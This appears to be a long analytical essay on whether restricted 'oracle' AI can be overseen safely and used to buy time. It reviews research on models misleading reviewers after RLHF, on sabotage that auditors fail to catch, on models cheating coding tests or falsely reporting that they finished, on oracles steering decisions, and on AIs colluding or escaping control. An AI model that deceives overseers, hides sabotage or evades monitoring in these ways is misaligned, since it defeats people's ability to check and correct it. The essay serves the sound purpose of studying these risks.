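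A proof sketch on a forum takes the argument further by describing a superintelligent oracle that can say only yes or no. The oracle first answers honestly to win people's trust. Any plan it wants them to carry out can be written as a finite string of ones and zeros, so it can eventually convey the plan through its answers. One reader objected that people would never ask a series of questions like "Is the first bit 1?" and could easily avoid doing so. Another replied that someone who wanted a program for taking over the world might ask them.

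The sketch proves that yes-or-no answers can convey any plan, but the oracle still depends on people to ask suitable questions and decode the replies. The more realistic danger is that ordinary answers will steer policy. Suppose a government lets an oracle settle 20 yes-or-no decisions, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is catastrophic. An oracle that answered at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it, but a hostile oracle that could foresee the consequences would choose it every time. Fixing the questions in advance would stop the oracle from influencing what people ask next, but it could still choose any combination. To prevent this, people would have to review the decisions as a set or make some of them without the oracle.

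### Predictors that imitate hostile authors

Even a predictor with no goal of manipulating anyone might produce manipulative text. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a system that predicts how a document continues. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution, which is roughly what people would have written at the time. To get a better document, people have to describe a situation in which one would exist, and the predictor then has to infer who would have written it.

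The more impressive a document is, the more likely its author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where the players in an exceptionally strong game were probably human in 1990 but almost certainly machines in 2022. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". If the most likely author is a hostile superintelligence, the predictor will write what it predicts such a system would write to deceive people. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues say it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was trying to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do.

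Ambitious requests are riskier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and that if it does, it will certainly publish a fake solution to alignment. If people have a 1 in 10 chance of publishing a solution themselves, the predictor should assign a probability of about 1% that a published solution came from the superintelligence. If their chance is only 1 in 10,000, that probability rises to about 91%.

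Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely. People could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, but safety researchers have kept working. This helps only up to a point, because a hostile AI could have faked the evidence of the disaster, and the predictor should favor that explanation if such an AI is more likely than the world described. Training only on old data would make hostile AI less plausible, but would also leave out much of the information the predictor needs. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI might manipulate people into writing what it wanted.

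Splitting a large problem into many modest requests would make it more plausible that a human wrote each answer. But people couldn't safely feed one answer into the next request, because years of research appearing overnight would suggest a powerful AI. And if each request has an independent 1% chance of producing text by a hostile author, people should expect about one such text per 100 requests.

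The remaining option is to ask for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this method cannot safely produce work that no conceivable human society could do. But they regard careful requests as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They are less sure that this picture fits models further trained with human feedback, as most commercial systems are.

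Bengio and colleagues designed their Predictor to avoid this kind of imitation by treating a hostile author's paper only as evidence of what somebody claimed. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, so its answers might leave out something important.

Experiments confirm that training text about AI affects a model's behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Adding documents about well-behaved AI is therefore a practical way for developers to make hostile imitation less likely. But the experiments do not show that a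 predictor would attribute an unusually good document to a hostile AI, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires.

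## Whether overseers can tell a good answer from a bad one

Limiting what an oracle gains or says can make bad answers rarer, but somebody still has to decide which answers to use. Defenders of restricted AI hope people can do this even when the system is far more capable than they are, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error. Once somebody suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer, regardless of who suggested them or why.

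### Where checking is easy and where it isn't

A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can read, so a fairly simple program can check it without any insight into the subject, even though finding the proof may take years. Proofs written for human readers are less reliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

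Overseers can only partly check code. They can run a program and see whether it does what they asked, but they can't try every input, and a program that works may still contain a security hole. Making sure that somebody else's program has no bugs can take longer than writing a correct one. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes AI agents that invented algorithms and other agents that reviewed them. The reviews caught many bugs and reduced exaggerated claims, but they couldn't guarantee that the algorithms were correct.

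Overseers can check an experiment by repeating it, but peer reviewers usually just read the paper. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Another team asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. These rates are low for work that experts had already approved, though a failed attempt doesn't prove the original result was wrong, since data may be missing or conditions may differ.

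It is much more doubtful that people can check a grand strategy or a theory of alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task "crisp" if experts can verify success and agree about it, and "fuzzy" if they can't. People do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, but on others their judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave this up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct this mistake because people kept doing experiments. But if people wrongly accept a theory that a superintelligence is safe, the first decisive test may be a disaster.

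### Can anyone check a decisive answer?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check the answers that matter most. A powerful AI considers options that people never think of, and its answers take effect in a world that people only partly understand. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act themselves, a plan for one must depend on something that the AI knows and they don't, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked.

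He compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were correct, they couldn't tell why the air would come out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics.

But if those people had managed to build the air conditioner, they could have felt the cold air. Overseers can test a result they couldn't have predicted, just as they could test a drug nobody can explain, but they may miss harms they don't look for. For decades, air conditioners used refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Scientists first warned of this in 1974, more than forty years after manufacturers introduced the chemicals.

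The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, gave the strongest reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field of research and development it's much easier to verify work than to produce it. In later discussion, he argued that a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important idea without being able to come up with it, and that testing a new chip is far easier than designing one. Christiano also rejects the assumption that safety depends on a single pivotal act. If AI can reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, overseers may never have to approve one enormous plan.

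Some readers objected that much of expertise lies in knowing what to ask. Someone who can't program can see that an app works, but may not think to ask whether it is secure or whether other programmers can modify it. Another objection is that an answer could be a thousand times easier to check than to find and still be too hard for any human reviewer to check.

Others pointed out that Christiano's examples come from people trying to do good work, while a hostile AI would be trying to fool its overseers. Christiano answered that it is probably much harder to make a chip that only seems useful than one that is. He added that if somebody did make a fake, recognizing a good argument against it would also be much easier than coming up with one. This is convincing for chips, because a buyer can run them, but less so for a theory of how to control a superintelligence, because nobody can safely run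 the decisive test.

Yudkowsky's claim therefore seems too strong for AI answers in general, but plausible for a single plan that everything depends on. Christiano's reply works best if people can divide the work into pieces and test each one.

### Mistakes, flattery and deception

A check that catches mistakes may not catch lies, so it matters why an answer is wrong.

A system may make an honest mistake. Second opinions, repeated experiments and ordinary tests catch these mistakes fairly well, because nothing makes them more likely where nobody is checking. But AI systems can still make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system that tests whether another model is scheming and puts "scheming" in the name of the test file, which reveals the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.

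Training can also shape answers to please the reviewer, even if nobody intends it. If developers reward answers people approve of, training tends to remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. More review of the same kind won't help much, because the system has adapted to it. Overseers need evidence that wasn't used in training, such as judgments by experts with much more time, tests the developers held back, or results from using the answer.

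A deceptive system gives a bad answer on purpose, and a long record of honest answers is only weak evidence that the next one is honest. Checks against deception have to work whatever the system's goals are. For example, people could repeat a calculation with tools that the system didn't write, or accept only answers that come with a formal proof.

It's often hard to tell from a bad answer which of these causes produced it. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Training that rewarded the appearance of success could produce this behavior without any longer-term scheme.

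### How well reviewers do in experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers reward a model for answers that people would rate highly, usually using an automatic scorer in place of people. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the answers, with bonuses for judging correctly, and gave them three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

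The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. Wen and colleagues compared approval on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the passage task, the share of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models backed up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to use.

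Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary training produced. A detector for one cause of bad answers may therefore be useless against another.

People given more than a few minutes would probably have done better, but overseers with thousands of answers to check won't have long for each. An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people difficult tasks and let them chat with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. So imperfect advice can help people who are able to question it, at least when the adviser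 isn't trying to fool them.

Scalable oversight is the general term for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model a separate rating for each role. They used the Elo formula from chess:

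*P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))*

Here *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is the opponent's. If the opponent is 400 points ahead in the game itself, the overseer wins about 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. For a general gap of that size, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of successful oversight:

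| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, and the estimates fall further as the capability gap grows.

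The games are crude models of real oversight. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and the debates assumed that the two sides would not cooperate to fool the judge. Still, the differences between the games suggest that overseers can gain a lot by choosing a form of review that favors them. Debate did best, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can steer a judge even when the verdict is correct, because they choose which true facts to present and how to frame them. These methods remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

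*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on review of complex research. A human expert playing a hostile AI carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors examined the work, usually several projects each, and knew that any given project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes per project, full records of the work and help from AI, and they could run their own experiments.

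The human auditors did little better than chance. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have found one. Of the 33 planted flaws, 16 were not even partially identified by any human auditor. The best AI auditors probably did better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% on the same comparison and fully identified 32% of the flaws. But when Shenoy and colleagues combined all the human and AI reports, 13 flaws still had not been fully identified.

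All the sabotage came from one person, who knew the honest results in advance, and auditors with more experience or time might have caught more of it. In another study, reported in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), Luo and colleagues found that audits of AI-made research were 53.7% accurate when they used only the finished manuscript and 81.5% accurate when they also used records of how the AI had done the work. Some of the flaws in that study had arisen naturally, while Shenoy and colleagues' expert was trying to hide every one. This may explain why full records helped the auditors in the Shenoy study so little, though the studies differed in other ways too.

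### Honest and dishonest advisers

Overseers who don't know which systems are honest could also ask several and compare their advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this with chess. A weak player would receive advice from an oracle that plays far better. The advice might be meant to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player would know only the probability of each. The experimenters would set that probability so that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. The experiment would show whether the player could do better by judging each suggestion than by ignoring them all.

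A dishonest oracle would have to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. An honest oracle's best move may look so strange that the player takes it for a trap, so the oracle might have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. If this also happens with real oracles, overseers who accept only answers they can follow will miss some of the most valuable ones.

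Miller and colleagues also describe cases in which people should follow advice from an oracle that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which. If the oracle has a 15% chance of being honest, following its advice gives at least a 15% chance of winning, compared with 10% for a guess. A chess player in a nearly lost position might reason the same way, and so might people who believe that catastrophe is almost certain without the oracle's help. They would then be relying on an oracle they could not check.

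Volunteers on a forum tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex played against a chess program while taking advice from one honest adviser and two liars. Alex won, but at the end thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. This liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the chess program played so badly that the chance never came. At one point the liar invented an objection to a move that the honest adviser favored. The objection turned out to be correct and may have saved Alex from losing.

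In the second game, a beginner played with much stronger advisers. He lost after following a liar's suggestion under time pressure, although the honest adviser had insisted it was a terrible blunder. He was also confused about chess notation and didn't realize there were two liars. The organizer later wrote that he only ever arranged these two games. They fit the idea that advice becomes harder to judge as the gap in skill grows, but two games can't show how often a weak player would succeed.

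Adding more overseers doesn't necessarily help if the same adviser can persuade all of them. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, found that an adviser who lied strategically gained more influence over people than an honest rival did. This held for individuals, pairs who could talk to each other, and groups that decided by majority.

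### What happens over thousands of answers

Even very good reviewers will let some sabotage through if they handle enough answers. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers, 10 of them sabotaged, and reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each sabotaged answer. The chance that they catch all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

The reviewers will also reject about 200 of the 9,990 good answers. On average, about 4% of their rejections (9 of 209) will be sabotaged answers. If they investigate every rejection, most of the work will go into false alarms. If they get used to false alarms and start overruling rejections, they will let more sabotage through.

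Shenoy and colleagues' auditors were much less accurate than this. At one cutoff for suspicion, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. At those rates, reviewers of the 10,000 answers would catch about 5 of the 10 sabotaged ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 honest ones.

Adding a second reviewer seems to be an easy improvement. If both reviewers have the original rates, work independently, and must both approve an answer, the chance that any sabotage gets through falls from 65% to about 10%, while false alarms roughly double to about 400. A third reviewer lowers that chance to about 1%.

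Deception can eliminate that improvement. The calculation gives each sabotaged answer an independent 10% chance of getting through, which may be reasonable for unrelated mistakes. But suppose the reviewers catch 90% in tests because they recognize nine out of ten kinds of flaw. A system that can identify the kind they miss can use it every time, and all ten sabotaged answers will get through. A second reviewer with the same blind spot will miss them too. The 90% figure comes from flaws that people planted or found, so it may be a poor guide to how often reviewers will catch flaws that a clever system chooses.

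AI reviewers are especially likely to share blind spots. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The points that two reviewers raised overlapped by 21.0% when both were AIs and by 3.1% when both were people. A panel of AI reviewers therefore provides fewer independent checks than it has members. *AGI Ruin* raises the further possibility that very capable AIs would agree to approve each other's sabotage.

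Even without any deception, overseers can also misjudge research that rests on shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten studies that each provide evidence that a new AI is safe. If each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance could be 10%. Reviewers who check the studies one at a time may approve every one and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

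### Formal proof and the specification gap

Machine-checked proof is the best case for overseers because the system's motives don't matter. A correct checker rejects an invalid step whether the system made a mistake or was trying to cheat, and it checks the ten-thousandth proof as thoroughly as the first. People have to trust the checker, but it can be a small program that they wrote themselves.

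The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed basing AI safety on proofs that a trusted checker can verify. An untrusted AI could design a program or a machine and supply a proof that the design meets a safety specification, a precise statement of what the design must and must not do. People would use the design only if the checker accepted the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend such guarantees to physical systems, including drones and machines that make DNA.

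The obvious weakness is the specification gap, meaning that the formal statement may not capture what people meant. Suppose people ask for a program that sorts a list of names, and specify only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. They also need to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Mathematics has the same problem. Someone who asks for whole numbers that satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, but forgets to require that they be positive, can get the correct but useless answer that all three are zero.

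People can spot gaps like these by reading a few lines, which is much easier than reading a long proof. But the specification for a large program can be as hard to write as the program itself. Specifying that a program does no harm elsewhere is even harder. One programmer gave the example of software that sends a series of normal requests to a database on another computer and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would need to describe every system the software might affect, including its undiscovered bugs.

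Proofs about the physical world also depend on how well the mathematical model matches reality. A critic of the proposal gave the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check that the landing software had no internal faults, but they couldn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so about 80% would remain even if the software were perfect.

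Biology is much harder to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, people would have to predict what it could do inside a human body. The critic pointed out that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems in ways that make proofs about them possible. CSER had answered the halting argument similarly. He argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. Researchers have begun to translate some of this knowledge into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. He also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and cited experts who thought it would prove theorems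 at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

The AI proofs of 2026 have made the effort of finding proofs a much weaker objection. The physical argument is less convincing. Another participant answered that engineers rarely calculate from fundamental laws and instead use approximations fitted to observations. Someone who knew only quantum theory and had never seen water freeze would have little idea how ice behaves under pressure. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't give anyone a usable model of a human body, let alone of how a government will respond to a plan.

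Omohundro's narrower aim is more realistic. He wants to protect infrastructure against hostile AI by proving that software has no security holes and that hardware doesn't leak secrets. Software is well suited to proof because people can describe its behavior exactly. Hardware is harder because a real chip may leak information in ways that a mathematical model of it leaves out, but engineers can test the chip and add safety margins.

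As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the overseers' work will be deciding what to prove. They may want the AI's help with this, since specifications for complicated systems are long and difficult to write. But a proof checker can't verify that a specification captures what they want, so they would have to judge it by reading and testing it. A deceptive system could hide its sabotage in the specification instead of in the proof.

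## Whether anything safe enough could buy time

Even if overseers can fully trust a proof, it helps hold off catastrophe only if somebody can use it to slow or stop the development of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky made this point in an imaginary conversation between a critic and a defender of oracles. The defender keeps tightening the restrictions to meet the critic's objections, until the system may well be safe but the critic can't see what anyone would do with it.

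### From an oracle to a single bit

The defender first proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The critic objects that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to define formally. The restriction also removes much of the benefit. An AI that could act and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. An oracle could match that by writing the program for such an AI, but an oracle capable of this would be no easier to build safely than the AI itself. If an oracle is only 0.01% safer than an AI that acts, the critic thinks it isn't worth the loss of power.

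The defender responds with tighter and tighter restrictions:

1. The computer sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms, and sends its answers by radio. The critic replies that the AI might find a way to signal through the radio waves that its own circuits give off.
2. The AI runs inside three layers of simulation and learns nothing about its hardware. The critic replies that it could manipulate the people who read its answers.
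3. Nobody tells it that people exist. The critic replies that it could work out a great deal by looking at its own code.
4. It sends only a few bits, at times that people control, so it can't hide a message in the timing. The critic doubts that a few bits could be of any use. The defender suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. The critic replies that an AI with the wrong goals could pick whichever policy leads to a hostile AI later.
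5. The AI proves theorems that people have chosen in advance, using Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A checker reads the proof and outputs 1 or 0, and then thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the checker.

The critic accepts that this last system, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, might be safe. It can't make a correct checker accept a false statement; it can only withhold a proof. People can therefore trust a 1 but learn little from a 0, which might mean that the statement is false, the proof is too hard, or the AI withheld it.

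The critic then says that the system is useless. The defender suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the critic asks how that would save the world. The defender says that the oracle could advance mathematics in general, which the critic calls one more contribution to a large pool. The defender replies that it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. The critic answers that this would hardly help alignment research, because researchers at Yudkowsky's own institute spent most of their time thinking of theorems. They very rarely had an exact theorem in mind without knowing whether it was true, and never for longer than about a week. If they had owned the oracle from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by only a week or a month.

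Finally, the defender proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. It might outline a design for an AI whose successors would keep its goals. The critic objects that an AI allowed to choose the design could hide a dangerous trick in it, even if every theorem about the design were true.

This is a strong argument against the one-bit prover, but it doesn't cover every restriction short of that. A group's chance of success is roughly:

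*P(success) = P(safe) × P(buys time, if safe)*

To use invented numbers, an unrestricted agent might have a 5% chance of being safe and a 90% chance of buying time if it is, for a 4.5% chance of success. For the one-bit prover, the chances might be 99% and 0.1%, for about 0.1%. For a boxed oracle that answers technical questions, they might be 40% and 15%, for 6%. The oracle does best in this example, although it is neither the safest nor the most useful of the three. The safe-but-useless trade-off defeats the proposal only if the product is low at every level of restriction. The formula also understates the advantage of safer systems because it treats all failures alike, even though an unsafe agent might kill people while a useless oracle leaves them where they were.

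### The case against a weak pivotal act

Yudkowsky makes the more general claim in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website. He says that when people propose using AI only for some harmless-sounding purpose, either the purpose turns out to need powerful and dangerous thinking, or achieving it doesn't stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. A sponge, for example, is safe, but building one won't keep a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

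Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend it, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. Tiny machines would have to find and destroy chips all over the world, so the AI that designed them would need the ability and permission to build nanotechnology. Such a system could kill everyone if its design failed. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its design works, whereas a weak system is safe because it can't do much.

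He then explains why nobody has found an act that is weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. If such an act needed little power, people could carry it out today. They can't, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Those people would therefore need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves.

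People already use machines to do things they can't do themselves, and most of those machines are harmless. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than anyone alive. The last step of the argument therefore follows only if others will soon build dangerous AI, stopping them takes one decisive act, and the ability to perform that act always comes with danger.

### How soon others catch up

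Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others will be able to. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. Even if the most powerful developers all held back, he thinks weaker ones would later gain the same ability, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

He doesn't derive those figures, but the leading companies do seem close together. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the competition over the Navier-Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger result on 20 November. Mathematical skill is different from the ability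 to destroy the world, but a lead of about two months would leave a cautious group very little time to act.

The group might also fail to predict when its chance will come. On the day of the Navier-Stokes announcement, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users of a forecasting site had expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and in about 2035 just before the release.

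Time matters much less in the version of the proposal where governments limit everyone. A narrow system that designs antibiotics could help make those limits acceptable, even though it couldn't stop anyone from building anything. But this version leaves the proposal's hardest task, limiting everyone, to governments.

### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Whether a partial measure is worth anything depends on how dangerous each rival is. Yudkowsky expects that a powerful AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If he is right and there are five rivals, stopping four of them only postpones the disaster until the fifth builds one.

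Suppose instead that each of the five has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A measure that halved each rival's risk would reduce this to 23%. Over five years, the same measure would reduce the risk only from 93% to 72%. It would be a poor permanent solution, but the proposal is meant only to buy time.

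In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no single actor could safely change the world that much. He concludes that none should try, and that many institutions could instead bring about the same result in stages, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become far more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on everyone, but the work could be divided, with one company designing the devices, another building them, and each country installing them on its own territory.

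Critch also thinks that even planning a pivotal act is harmful. If a laboratory intended to burn everyone's chips, its rivals might fear that it would destroy the world by mistake, and so rush to act first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and ignore borders. Its chief executive might then worry that one of them would steal the AI and use it against the company for the greater good. Critch thinks a distributed process would be safer and more practical to attempt, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

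Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning chips only because the description was vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, control the devices, and deal with countries that refused to take part. Other commenters raised technical problems. An engineer pointed out that a pulse device might be a missile, which would be a problem if the suspected AI were in China or Russia. A detector would either act on weak evidence and shut down innocent people's computers, or wait for strong evidence and miss a careful AI. Keeping the detector accurate would take constant software updates, and an AI could attack the people who wrote them.

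A defender of pivotal acts added that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause harm or more likely to prevent it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked new tests. This reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, extra partners and procedures might make an AI project less likely to cause a disaster, but also too slow to prevent one elsewhere.

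Critch is convincing about how rivals would react to a group that planned to act alone, but the hard part of the immune system is enforcement, and it stays hard when many institutions divide the work. A distributed process does lower the demands on restricted AI, since no single answer has to save the world, and Christiano made a similar point about checking answers. A boxed theorem prover, for example, could help make the internet more secure by proving that widely used programs lack certain kinds of flaw, but it couldn't decide whose computers to switch off or make anyone accept the decision.

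### Whether power has to be dangerous

Yudkowsky doesn't think that powerful AI is always dangerous. He has said that a shallow theorem prover might be possible. If proofs alone could save the world, he said in a passage quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, building one would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. So for mathematics, the disagreement is mostly about whether any theorem would help enough.

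In a discussion with alignment researchers, one participant suggested a candidate. The theorem would state that some method of choosing actions never creates, while it runs, another goal-seeking process that works against its own goal. A suitable proof would also supply the method. One of the researchers answered that choosing well is easy to describe:

*f(w) = the action a that makes U(w(a)) largest*

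Here *w* describes the outcome that each action leads to, and *U* measures how good an outcome is. When the number of actions is finite, nobody needs an AI to prove that such a method exists. The hard part is writing down *w* and *U*, which would take a good enough description of the world, a way to calculate what follows from each action, and a way to judge the results. People who could put all that into a theorem would already have solved most of the alignment problem and would hardly need the prover.

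Another reply used the example of asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. Anyone who could state a theorem that the AI would do this, the reply went, would already have done more than all the work of aligning it. The participant then suggested a lesser achievement, an AI that reliably pursued whatever simple goal people gave it. Such an AI might destroy the world while making the strawberries, but it would still be progress, because nobody knows how to reliably give an AI even a bad goal.

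The researchers' reply is strong against theorems that an AI is aligned, because the specification gap is widest there. It's weaker against theorems about ordinary software, which people can often state. Proving those theorems could improve security, but it wouldn't keep a determined company from training a more powerful AI.

Outside mathematics, power and danger are harder to separate, because useful work usually requires knowledge of the world. In another discussion, a researcher considered what an AI would need in order to design a faster computer chip. It would have to understand existing factories and tools in detail, and discuss the design with people who could explain which compromises they would accept. To also build a new factory, it would have to buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Each added ability makes the system more useful, and most also make it better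 at influencing people or getting around restrictions.

### A plan to buy time with money

*An AI-in-a-box success model* includes a fairly specific plan for turning an oracle's answers into time. Its author calls it "stupid" and offers it only to get others to think of something better:

1. Make $100 billion. People ask the oracle for an easily understood program that predicts share prices, then test the program by trading.
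2. Find out what every researcher working on general AI is doing. The profits pay for an intelligence organization larger than the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the oracle supplies ways to break into computers.
3. Get the researchers to stop, for example by bribing them.

Trading seems to suit an oracle whose answers people want to test before rewarding it. The author, who has worked in high-frequency trading, says that a program might make 1,000 trades in 50 markets within a day, and that 550 profitable ones would be good evidence that it works. If each trade were an independent coin toss, the chance of doing that well by luck would be less than one in 1,000. But prices in different markets often move together. If the 1,000 trades were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the chance of a 55% success rate or better by luck would be about 18%, so people would need a longer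 test. A strategy that works with small trades may also stop working when larger ones move prices.

The $100 billion budget is smaller than it seems. The author puts the NSA's spending at $10 billion a year and imagines an organization that spends ten times as much. That organization would use up the budget in one year. If none of the money went to bribes, it would last ten years at the NSA's rate of spending.

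The plan is weakest at the third step. The author admits that bribery wouldn't work as described, says that stopping the researchers may well be the hardest part, and doesn't explain how to do it. Governments would be the biggest worry, since they are hard to buy off and don't need the money. Yet the author thinks a group that got this far might hold off other AI projects for a decade or more.

A commenter on *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, the same author's follow-up, pointed out that it contained two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. If money is what's missing, a billionaire could pay for the second plan today. The author agreed and added that this would avoid the wait for the AI. The exchange supports Yudkowsky's argument. The plan uses the oracle for tasks whose results people can check, but the obstacle is other people's refusal to stop, and the oracle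 does almost nothing to change that.

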